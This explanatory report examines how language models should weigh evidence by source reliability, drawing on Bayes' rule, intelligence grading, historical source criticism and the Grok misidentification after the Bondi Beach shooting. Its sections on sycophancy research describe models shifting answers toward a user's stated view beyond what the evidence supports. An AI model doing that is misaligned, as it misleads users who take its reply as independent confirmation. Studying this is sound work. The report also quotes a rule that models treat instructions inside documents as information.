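# Evaluating whether language models weigh evidence by source reliability

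## What it means to weigh evidence by its source

Weighing evidence by its source means deciding how strongly to believe a claim based on who made it, how they learned it, and whether anyone else confirmed it independently. Historians, judges and intelligence officers do this as part of their work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, now have to do it too, because people ask them questions on which the available documents conflict.

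After a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, sources disagreed in this way about the name of a bystander who was filmed wrestling a gun from an attacker. News organisations and the Sydney authorities verified the video, and local outlets named the man as Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old fruit shop owner, according to the European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *The Bondi Beach terror attack*. The German broadcaster DW reported that the premier of New South Wales visited him in hospital. Other reports named the bystander as Edward Crabtree, an IT professional. That name appears to have started with a single article on a website called The Daily, which looked like a national news outlet. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* points out that someone registered the site on the day of the attack. Social media users then spread the name. Full Fact's *Man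 who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* describes one post on X that users reposted more than 2,000 times, and other posts that carried screenshots of the site.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, at first named Crabtree as the hero. Startup Daily, an Australian technology news site, followed its replies. For about an hour Grok gave Crabtree's name to several users, then switched between the two names, and then called the Crabtree story AI-generated fake news. It still occasionally gave the wrong name after users had corrected it repeatedly. When Information Age asked xAI how this had happened, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies", which did not explain what Grok had drawn on for its first answer.

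### Reliability, independence and provenance

A source is the person, outlet, instrument or study where a piece of information originates. A report is one statement of a claim that a reader or model receives. The Daily was one source, and each of the many posts that repeated its article was a report.

Source reliability is how likely a source is to be right, judged by its record, competence and motives. The Daily had no record because it had not existed the day before. When a source has no record, readers rely on impressions. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes two terms for these impressions from research on human judgement: presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. Either can mislead. Whoever built The Daily gave the article a byline, "Rebecca Chen",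 with the title of senior crime reporter, which made the article seem as credible as readers presume newspapers to be.

Information credibility is how believable a claim is given its content and everything else the reader knows, whoever makes it. It is separate from reliability, which is a property of the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. Calculators are very reliable sources, but the correct answer is 127, and anyone who redoes the calculation can reject this output. A quicker check of only the last digit would catch 138 but miss 137. Intelligence officers grade the source and the information separately, using a scheme called the Admiralty Code.

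Two reports are independent when, given the truth, their errors are unrelated because different people gathered the information separately. A second independent report that agrees with the first corroborates it. If the second reporter copied the first, the agreement adds no evidence, and a reader who treats it as further support is double counting.

To tell which reports are independent, a reader has to know their provenance, the path a claim took from first observation through every copy and retelling. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) distinguishes an original observer, who makes a record, from a relay, who passes it on without adding any observation. Two messengers who carry the same observer's record provide only one piece of evidence. In the Bondi case, however many posts repeated the name Crabtree, they traced back to one web page. Local news outlets and a premier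 who had met the man supported the name Ahmed al Ahmed.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory turns these distinctions into numbers. Bayes' rule describes how a belief ought to change when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that 50% is 1:1 and 80% is 4:1. The rule is then

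odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. The prior is the belief before the report, and the posterior is the belief after it.

When a question has two possible answers and there is no reason to favour either, each has a prior probability of 50%, or odds of 1:1. If a source that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, supports one of them, the odds of that answer rise. The source would support it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and the odds become 4:1, or 80%. A second, independent source of the same quality that supports the same answer multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, or about 94%. If the second report is instead a copy of the first,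 the copyist would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

| What arrives after the first report | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 4:1 | 80% |
| Agreement from an independent source, right 80% of the time | 4 | 16:1 | about 94% |
| A copy of the first report | 1 | 4:1 | 80% |
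| Contradiction from an independent source, right 80% of the time | 1/4 | 1:1 | 50% |

Sources with some shared information, such as two reporters who attended the same briefing, usually fall between the copy and the independent witness.

Counting copies of a claim as independent evidence can make a reader far too confident. Suppose a rumour begins with a source that is right only 55% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, so a reader who starts at even odds should be 55% confident in the rumour, however often people repeat it. If the reader mistakes twenty copies for independent reports, they multiply by 1.22 twenty times and reach odds of about 55:1, or 98% confidence.

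Kawada and Kellis write the rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. For a question with two answers, a source of reliability *r* adds log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports. At 80% reliability, it adds log 4, or about 1.39. Questions with more answers need a further term, because the source can then be wrong in several ways. If an 80% reliable source spreads its errors evenly over four wrong answers, it gives each one with probability 0.05, so its report favours the named answer over any one rival by 0.8 to 0.05, or 16 to 1. If all five answers were equally likely beforehand, the named one still ends at 80%. A fallible source is more likely to give a wrong answer by mistake if many people would give it, so hearing that answer is less informative.

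A case from Zhang and colleagues shows how an observer's record enters the calculation. Two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The one who says upper was right in 7 of 8 earlier verified cases, and the other in 4 of 8. Because eight cases is a short record, a common correction adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to each, which gives 8 out of 10 and 5 out of 10. The better observer's report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The other observer's report has a ratio of 1, so it can be left out of the calculation. If no other evidence favors either cabinet, the probability that the binder is in the upper one is 80%.

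A reader can therefore reason well and still be wrong, as will happen here one time in five. For this reason, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support the model had when it made the change, not by whether the new answer was true. By this standard, a model that follows a baseless rumour has updated badly even if the rumour leads it to a correct answer.

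### Where a model meets evidence

A language model gets evidence from its training and from its prompt. During training, developers adjust the model's internal parameters so that it predicts large amounts of text, and the model can then reproduce some of the text's claims without being given a document. Its prior knowledge is the information it retains this way, before it processes the evidence in a prompt. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, which may include documents, search results, the output of software tools and the user's own statements.

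*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a paper on how models read documents that change over time, distinguishes three ways of asking a model a question. The model can receive the question alone and answer from its parameters. It can receive the question with the documents that contain the answer. Or it can receive the question with whatever a search system has fetched, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Search assistants work in this third way, which adds a difficulty because the search system chooses passages for their closeness to the question, and twenty pages that copy one article may all be close to it.

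The two routes interfere with each other. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes conflicts between what a model stored in training and what its prompt contains, and also conflicts within the stored knowledge, where training texts disagreed. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, prior knowledge sets the starting odds, and strong prior odds can hide the effect of later evidence. Suppose a model is 99% confident in a fact (odds of 99:1) and a document contradicts it. If the document's source is right 60% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to about 98.5%. If the source is right 95% of the time, it should fall to about 84%. The model's best answer is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only that answer cannot tell whether the model weighed the source correctly or ignored it.

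Prior knowledge can also make a model look better at weighing sources than it is. If the more reliable source agrees with what the model learned in training, the model may answer correctly without considering the source. Schuster and colleagues address both problems by inventing the people, organisations and events in their questions, along with the newspapers and agencies that report on them, so the model can rely little on memory. This makes the test less realistic, because readers and models usually know something about a subject and the outlets that cover it.

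Evidence from training is harder to weigh by source than evidence in a prompt. A prompt can include a claim's author and date, and the author's track record. When a model recalls a fact from its parameters, it may have no usable information about where the fact came from. Unless the developers removed duplicates, a claim that appeared on a thousand web pages could also have influenced the model a thousand times during training.

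### Recognition and influence

A model might be able to identify which observer has the better record and still ignore that record when it says where the binder is. Zhang and colleagues center their study on this possibility, and they distinguish recognition from influence. Recognition is a model's ability to say, when asked directly, which source is better or which reports share an origin. Influence is how much a change in a source's reliability or provenance affects the model's final answer.

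To test recognition, a tester describes both observers' histories and asks which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports. To test influence, the tester asks which cabinet the evidence better supports, then swaps the two histories, leaves every other word unchanged, and asks again. These two prompts form a matched pair because they differ only in the feature being tested. Suppose a model chooses the lower cabinet in 10 of 100 such cases when the observer who supports that choice has the poorer record, and in 70 of 100 when the same observer has the better record. The influence of the histories is then 60 percentage points. The tester asks each question in a new conversation because a model's answer about which observer is better may affect its later choice of cabinet.

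How much the histories should influence a model's answer depends on the rest of the evidence. In the binder case with no other evidence, swapping the histories should lower the probability that the binder is in the upper cabinet from 80% to 20%, so a model that must pick one cabinet should change its choice every time. If a trustworthy inspector had just opened the lower cabinet and found the binder there, the histories should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating greater sensitivity to a cue as better judgement in general.

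Kawada and Kellis make a similar distinction for the content of a claim. They measure separately whether a model can judge a proposed answer correctly and whether it then adopts that answer, since a model could judge the calculator's 137 to be wrong and still use it in the next step.

### Obeying instructions and pleasing the user

Models also have rules about whom to obey, which are easy to confuse with judgements about whom to believe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command" that determines whose request the model should carry out when instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users conflict. A user may be entitled to decide the format of a summary and still be mistaken about the facts in it.

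Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, states that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It also states that Claude should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information about that document, not as commands. An email containing an instruction to forward a file is therefore evidence that somebody wants the file forwarded. The email's factual claims have to be judged separately, using the sender's reliability and whatever else is known.

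Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views beyond what the evidence warrants. It is hard to separate from weighing evidence because the user is also a source. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a rational listener should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a changed answer doesn't prove sycophancy. They compare the model's estimate with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. They measure sycophancy by how much more the estimate shifts when the opinion comes from the user than when it comes from the third party. This assumes that the user is no better informed than the third party. Where users plausibly know more, for instance about their own symptoms or their own company, part of the extra shift is reasonable.

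Shapira and colleagues add that the user is also the audience for the answer. A model might shift its answer towards a user's claim because it gives the claim too much weight as evidence, or because the user will read the reply. To tell these two causes apart, a tester can keep the claim in the prompt and change who will read the answer.

### Why it matters to people who rely on summaries

Someone who reads ten articles can notice that eight of them quote the same press release, but someone who asks a model to summarise the ten may get one confident sentence and can't see how well the model weighed the sources. The Grok reply that Startup Daily quoted stated Crabtree's age, job and wounds as fact. Links to sources help only the readers who follow them, and several links can look like corroboration even when every page repeats the same original.

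The model's answer is also a report that its reader has to weigh. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines a user who tells a chatbot what they suspect and receives supporting examples that the chatbot chose by assuming the suspicion was correct. The user mistakes the examples for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule to them without error. To use the numbers from the earlier example, someone who is 80% sure of a claim may count a chatbot's repetition of it as a second source of the same quality and move to 94%. Because the reply only copied their own opinion, they should have stayed at 80%.

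## Standards from intelligence grading and historical source criticism

A tester needs a standard of good practice to judge whether a model weighs sources well. Bayes' rule covers the arithmetic, but not how to find out whether a source is reliable or whether two reports share an origin. Intelligence services and historians have written rules for these earlier steps, and psychologists have tested how trained people apply some of them.

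### The Admiralty Code

According to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An officer who receives a report grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. B2, for example, means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) explains each grade.

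| Source reliability | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information in the past |
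| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

| Information credibility | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it, and it fits the other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; fits the other information on the subject |
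| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed; possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

F and 6 come last in the lists, but they are not the worst grades. In NATO's 2003 wording, F is for a source that nobody has used before, and 6 is for information so new that an officer has nothing to compare it with. An officer gives an E only to a source with a history of false reports. The Daily, the day-old website that named the wrong man after the Bondi Beach shooting, would have started as an F. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is usually wrong gives a reader reason to favour the opposite answer, but if the source has no record, the reader has to fall back on how often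 sources of that kind are right. Professionals seem to make this distinction. In an experiment that Icard describes, the average probabilities they attached to F and 6 fell between those for the favourable grades (A to C and 1 to 3) and those for the unfavourable ones.

The top credibility grade, 1, requires an independent source. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies Bayes' rule to intelligence from human informants, quotes the 2003 rule. An officer may give a 1 only if the new report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information. If the officer can't guarantee this, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough, the grade is 2. Under this rule, thousands of reposts of the name Crabtree could not have justified a 1.

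### How officers use the grades

Officers should choose the letter and the number separately. A trusted agent can pass on an implausible rumour (A5), and a known liar can say something that other people have confirmed (E1). In practice officers rarely give such grades. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings from a US Army field exercise in 1968. According to Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Icard's counts show that 608 of 695 rated reports (87%) had matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, including 518 graded B2. The officers left more than half of the 36 possible combinations unused.

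Officers may often choose B2 because it protects them by recommending the information without sounding overconfident, an explanation that *From Unreliable Sources* repeats from earlier research. The letter and number can also match for a more innocent reason. Samet points out that when an officer knows only who made a claim, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the claim is true. The number then only repeats the letter, so a later reader who treats them as two pieces of evidence counts the source's record twice.

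In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace tested officers on an intelligence course. The officers' letter ratings differed from the instructors' answers about 15% of the time, and their number ratings differed about 49% of the time. A flow diagram that broke the task into simple questions didn't improve the results.

Samet examined how officers read grades assigned by someone else. The participants were 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, who completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined that a computer fault had removed half of each rating and estimated how likely each missing grade was. Ten captains treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, so they thought a report with a C was most likely to carry a 3.

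In another task, the captains read two reports predicting attacks on different camps and chose which attack was more likely. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 against C1. Over 100 such choices, they favoured the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain relied mainly on the letter in both sessions. The captains also estimated the probability that a report was true for each combination of grades. One step down in credibility lowered their estimates by about 15 percentage points on average, and one step down in reliability lowered them by about 7. Their estimates averaged 38% for A5 reports and 75% for E1 reports.

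The captains may have been right to prefer the number. They had to judge whether an event would happen, and the number is already a judgement about that, while the letter bears on it only indirectly. A source's unreliability also matters less when other sources have confirmed its report.

The wording of the grades caused a clearer problem. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings. But they disagreed about what the grades meant in numbers, so the same letter could lead one reader to believe a report and another to doubt it. When the captains were given only the letter C, "fairly reliable", their estimates of the probability that the report was true ranged from 40% to 80%. For E, "unreliable", the estimates ranged from 5% to 55%.

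Each captain's probability ratings stayed fairly stable between the two sessions, but they didn't always match that captain's choices. Kelly and colleagues report that in a third of cases, the captain had rated the rejected report as more probable than the chosen one, or as equally probable.

Kelly and colleagues ran two newer experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six combinations of grades without a report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. In both groups, the two grades had strong effects of about equal size on the ratings. The analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information, in line with the captains' preference, but showed no clear preference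 between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The non-experts showed no clear preference in any of these pairs.

Trustworthiness ratings followed a different pattern. Analysts rated the information from the better source higher in all three pairs, and non-experts did so in two, although both groups were asked to rate the information, not the source. The choice of word therefore changed how much weight people gave to the source. A tester could get different results from a model by asking how trustworthy a claim is instead of how likely it is to be true.

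Participants answered most of the questions twice, which let Kelly and colleagues check their consistency. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues found that analysts were most consistent when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5. However, these matching grades produce ratings near the ends of the scale, and the study's scoring formula gave larger errors to ratings near the middle. With a new formula, the analysts were least consistent on matching grades and most consistent on moderately mismatched ones such as A3. The new formula may have contributed to this reversal because it mildly penalises extreme ratings. Non-experts were also more consistent on moderate mismatches than on complete ones, but their consistency on matching grades did not differ clearly from either.

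### Criticisms of the code and proposed repairs

The credibility scale combines two different judgements. Grade 1 requires independent confirmation, while grades 2 to 5 mostly describe how well a claim fits what the officer already knew. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that these belong in different parts of Bayes' rule, since earlier knowledge sets the prior and a further independent source is new evidence. Combining them can also penalise a source for being the first to report something. Under the definitions Icard gives, a possible claim with no other information about it gets a 4, "doubtfully true". NATO's 2003 wording seems fairer because it gives completely new information a 6.

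The reliability scale gives each source a single letter, though a source's accuracy may vary by subject and circumstance. An agent who reports well on troop movements may know little about a government's plans. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how an adversary could build up a source's record of accuracy with many true but unimportant reports, then use that source to pass a single damaging lie. The essay also cites the criticism that NATO's standard doesn't distinguish sources who observed an event from sources who heard about it.

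The code also gives officers no rule for combining its letter and number into one probability, or for comparing rival explanations. Combining several reports is harder still. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, consider an organisation that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, each marked "middle" confidence. They found no clear answer to whether the second warning should raise or lower the organisation's confidence. Together, the reports should be reassuring if both analysts first thought the threat was serious and then became less sure, but alarming if both first saw no threat and then began to worry.

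To combine two analysts' probability estimates, an organisation needs to know what probability each analyst started from. Suppose both analysts end at 60% and each used separate evidence. If they both started at 80%, each analyst's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.375, and the two together lower the probability to 36%. If they both started at 20%, each ratio is 6 and the combined probability is 90%.

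Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single number, the probability that the report is true, based on all available information. Of the 37 captains, 21 supported a single scale. A number would remove the ambiguity of "fairly reliable", although officers would have to learn to give accurate probabilities. A single number would also hide the reasons behind the judgement. If a source later turned out to be a fabricator, a reader couldn't tell how much a 70% estimate had depended on that source. Samet would therefore keep a separate, regularly updated record of each source's accuracy, possibly with different entries for different kinds of information.

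Icard keeps both grades but makes credibility the main one, using it to set a starting degree of belief that the source's reliability then adjusts. This matches how Samet's captains behaved, but their behaviour doesn't show that it is the right way to weigh evidence, and the later experiments found the two grades about equally influential. *From Unreliable Sources* recommends using Bayes' rule directly, with credibility as the prior and reliability as the likelihood, and comparing the results for rival hypotheses. Kantor and colleagues suggest that every report state whether it is the first report of an incident or derives from an earlier one, a simpler change that would help with any of these systems.

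### Rules from historical source criticism

Historians usually can't question their sources, so they have developed ways to test documents. Ernst Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889) and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) describe these methods as they stood at the end of the nineteenth century. Both manuals distinguish between external criticism, which establishes where a document came from, and internal criticism, which assesses whether its statements are credible.

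External criticism begins with authenticity, meaning whether the document comes from the author, time and place it claims. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, in which a fourth-century emperor supposedly granted the pope power over the western empire, was a forgery. His evidence included Latin terms from a later period. A similar check on The Daily would have compared the site's appearance as an established news outlet with its registration date.

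The historian next checks whether the source derives from another. If a chronicler copied a passage from an older text that survives, the historian uses the older text and gives the copy no weight of its own. The same chronicle may also describe events the chronicler saw firsthand, so the historian has to check derivation passage by passage.

In internal criticism, the historian asks whether the witness had access to the event, was competent to understand it, and described it sincerely. A witness may fail only one of these tests. An honest soldier may have stood too far away to see who fired first, and a minister who attended a meeting may have reason to lie about it. Langlois and Seignobos apply these questions to each statement rather than to the whole document, because the same author may be truthful about dates and misleading about motives. The Admiralty Code's single letter for source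 reliability does not record this difference.

Historians then compare the remaining statements and count agreement only between independent observations. Langlois and Seignobos warn against the tendency to find agreement more convincing the closer it is. Two witnesses who see the same event separately normally differ in their details and wording, so accounts that match throughout probably share an origin. Agreement on a few points between accounts that otherwise differ is better evidence.

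*From Unreliable Sources* gives a probabilistic version of this rule. Suppose an analyst asks someone for a seven-digit code, and the person has forgotten it and guesses. The answer is nearly worthless as evidence. But if a second person, with no contact with the first, gives the same seven digits, the match is hard to explain by chance, because two random guesses would agree only one time in ten million. The analyst still has to rule out other explanations, such as both people reciting a familiar taxi number, but two very unreliable sources together provide strong evidence that the match is not a coincidence. On a yes-or-no question, two people guessing at random agree half the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Independent agreement is therefore more informative when the claim is specific enough to have many possible wrong answers.

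When there is only one source, added detail makes an account less likely to be true, because each detail is another thing that could be false. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, German and American services believed it partly because it was so detailed, although no independent witness supported it.

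The Iraq case also shows that sources can agree without copying each other. Much of the less specific testimony about Iraqi weapons came from opponents of the government who wanted other countries to intervene. This shared interest made them likely to make the same claim whether or not it was true, so their reports weren't independent in the sense used here. Communication between witnesses doesn't always destroy independence, however. An investigator may tell one witness that another has talked, without revealing what that person said. The first testimony then causes the second but doesn't supply its content.

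### How shared errors reveal copying

Nineteenth-century editors of ancient and medieval texts, among them the German philologist Karl Lachmann, used scribes' mistakes to reconstruct works that survived only in later copies. A scribe who copies a manuscript usually reproduces its errors and adds new ones. If two manuscripts omit the same line or contain the same strange misreading, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost copy that had the error.

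Shared correct readings don't show that manuscripts descend from the same defective copy, since scribes may have preserved the original text separately. Suppose ten manuscripts of a chronicle survive, and nine give the size of an army as 3,000 while the tenth gives 8,000. The nine also lack a sentence, present in the tenth, without which the story doesn't make sense. This suggests that all nine descend from one defective copy. The editor should then count them as one manuscript when weighing the two figures, though 8,000 may still be wrong.

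Shared errors are imperfect evidence of copying. Two scribes can independently make the same easy mistake, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next, so unusual errors are better evidence than common ones. A careful scribe may also correct an error and so remove the sign of copying. Some scribes compared two manuscripts and took readings from both, so their copies have more than one parent.

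The same reasoning applies to news. Reporters working separately may all name the right man, but they are unlikely to all invent the name Edward Crabtree, so the shared error was a sign that their reports had a common origin. Researchers have since developed statistical methods that detect copying between databases and websites in a similar way.

### Grading the people who pass a report on

The historical rules so far concentrate on the first observer and on whether later writers copied, but Muslim scholars developed a detailed system for judging the people in between. After the death of the Prophet Muhammad in 632, statements attributed to him, called hadith, passed through long chains of narrators. Raja (2026) summarises how scholars judged these narrators in *Grading the Narrators*. Each hadith had to come with its chain, or *isnād*. Scholars kept biographical records of the narrators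 and graded their integrity separately from their precision, and they could trust a narrator on one subject but not on another. A gap in the chain lowered the hadith's grade, as did a single weak narrator, however good the others were.

Another chain could raise the grade if it was independent of the first. Scholars also examined the content separately, because a chain of excellent narrators could still transmit a faulty text. The Admiralty Code similarly separates reliability from credibility. Raja notes that Western historians such as Joseph Schacht have questioned whether these methods authenticated the early material, and borrows the procedure without taking a position on that question.

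The weakest-link rule is one way to grade a chain. *From Unreliable Sources* instead defines reliability as the share of information that survives transmission and multiplies this share across the links. If five people in turn each preserve 90% of what they receive, about 59% is left. Under the weakest-link rule, this chain would get the same grade as each person in it. That rule is easier to apply when grades are words rather than numbers, but it doesn't account for the small losses that build up in a long chain.

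Raja adapts the hadith system to databases that AI models compile from documents. The narrators are the original source, the program that extracts its text, and the models that summarise and combine it. Each narrator has a separate grade for each subject, and a new version of a model starts without a grade instead of inheriting the previous version's. The system also checks whether a claim contradicts the rest of the database. It uses the narrators' grades and this check to decide whether to serve the claim to users, send it to a human reviewer or quarantine it. If a claim from highly graded narrators contradicts the database, a person reviews it, since either the source or the database may be wrong.

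In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system quarantined every claim whose chain included a rejected narrator. This shows that the program applied its rule, but not that the grades were right. A separate part of the test measured whether the system could work out the narrators' grades from audits of their claims. It recovered three of the four grades but gave none to the narrator with the highest error rate, which appeared too rarely in the audit data. The system also couldn't be made to serve more than 4.8% of the claims, because its content checker couldn't verify most ordinary text.

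An earlier trial found 19 contradictions between physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were correct in their own setting. One book gave momentum as mass times velocity, which holds for everyday objects, and another gave the formula for a particle of light. A reader who finds two sources in conflict should therefore check that both describe the same situation before deciding that one is unreliable.

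### From standards to demands on a model

The table restates these standards as behaviour that a tester can look for in a model. Each demand applies only when the rest of the evidence stays the same.

| Standard | Origin | Demand on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and credibility are judged separately | Admiralty Code; hadith scholarship | The model can call a good source's claim implausible, or a poor source's claim well supported, without changing its assessment of the source |
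| An unknown source is not treated as a bad one | Grade F | The model gives more weight to a source with no record than to one with a record of false reports |
| Missing information is not treated as contradiction | Grade 6 | The model doesn't call a claim false only because nothing else in the prompt mentions it |
| Confirmation requires independence | Grade 1; source criticism | The model's confidence rises more after a separate observation than after a report of uncertain origin |
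| Copies count once | Source criticism; shared errors | The model's confidence stays the same when it receives further copies of a report, including copies that it can recognise only by an unusual shared mistake |
| Access, competence and sincerity can fail separately | Source criticism | The model discounts an honest witness who couldn't see the event, and a well-placed witness who has a reason to lie |
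| Reliability depends on the subject | Source criticism; hadith scholarship | The model gives a source's record more weight when it concerns the same kind of claim |
| Every link in a chain matters | Hadith scholarship | The model's confidence falls when an unreliable person relays a report, even if a reliable person passes it on afterwards |
| Specific agreement counts for more | *From Unreliable Sources* | The model gains more confidence when independent sources agree on an unlikely detail than when they agree on a yes-or-no answer |
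| Grades have a stable meaning | Samet; Kelly and colleagues | The model gives "fairly reliable" about the same weight each time, and its choices between reports match the probabilities it states |

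## How much a second report should count

The rules of intelligence officers and historians cover whether a report should raise or lower a reader's confidence, but not by how much. To score the probability that a language model states, a tester needs a correct probability to compare it with. Bayes' rule easily gives one if the reader knows how reliable each source is and the reports are either fully independent or exact copies. But readers often don't know how reliable a source is, and many reports are related without being copies. The tester can still calculate an exact answer in both cases if they state their assumptions.

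### A source that may be reliable or may be guessing

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) analyses a source whose reliability is unknown. It assumes that the source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, saying "yes" at some fixed rate whatever the truth is. The reader doesn't know which, so a single report changes the reader's belief about both the claim and the source.

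Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, the source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source says "yes" half the time. The source says "yes". There are four possible situations:

| Claim | Source | Probability beforehand | Chance of a "yes" | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| True | Guessing | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| False | Reliable | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
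| False | Guessing | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, the overall chance of hearing "yes". The claim is true in 0.075 of that, so its probability rises to 0.075 ÷ 0.30 = 0.25. The source is reliable in 0.05 of it, so trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17. With *h* for the prior probability of the claim, *r* for the chance that the source is reliable and *a* for the random "yes" rate, the general formulas are

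probability of the claim after a "yes" = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

probability that the source is reliable after a "yes" = *hr* ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

A "yes" report makes the reader believe the claim more and the source less, because it rules out only the situation in which the claim is false and the source is reliable. That situation made up half of the probability that the claim was false and most of the probability that the source was reliable, so ruling it out lowers both.

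The reader should not now weigh the same report again using the lower trust of 0.17. That would penalise the report twice for being surprising, and so give the claim a probability of only about 0.13.

### Whether a surprising claim should lower trust

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that childhood vaccination causes autism. Anna thinks the claim is false, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, however, a low prior alone doesn't justify this, because by the second formula trust falls only if *h* is smaller than *a*, meaning that a guessing source would make the claim more often than a reliable one.

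On a yes-or-no question, a source that guesses will often give either answer by chance, so reporting an unlikely answer lowers trust in the source. When there are many possible answers, a guesser is less likely to pick any particular one, so the same report can raise trust instead. For example, if the claim still has a prior of 0.10 but a guesser would pick it only 5% of the time, one report raises the claim's probability to 0.70 and trust in the source to 0.67.

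Agreement from other sources can also restore lost trust. In the worked case, a second independent source of the same kind that says "yes" raises the probability of the claim from 0.25 to 0.50 and trust in the first source from 0.17 to 0.33. A third raises them to 0.75 and 0.50, and a fourth to 0.90 and 0.60. Madsen compared people's revisions of trust with this model and describes the predicted path of trust as U-shaped.

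With enough witnesses, an unlikely claim can become more credible than a likely one. *Testimony*, a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each witness to a theft has a 0.5 chance of being reliable and otherwise picks a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, one witness makes the named suspect's guilt 75% probable, and a second who names the same person makes it 90%. If there are a hundred, one witness makes it only about 50%, but two who agree make it 99%.

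The main objection to lowering trust in this way is that it relies on the reader's own beliefs. If Anna is wrong about something, she will lose trust in the people who are right about it. Merdes and colleagues distinguish this from judging a source by how its past claims turned out, which requires knowing the outcomes. They simulated readers who started with no view about a claim and received ten reports on it from one source. Readers who revised their trust after each report were hardly more accurate than readers who kept it fixed at 0.66. Some used a more flexible model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for sources that systematically lie. Even they failed to recognise a consistent liar, because they started out trusting it a little and so took its ten lies as confirmations.

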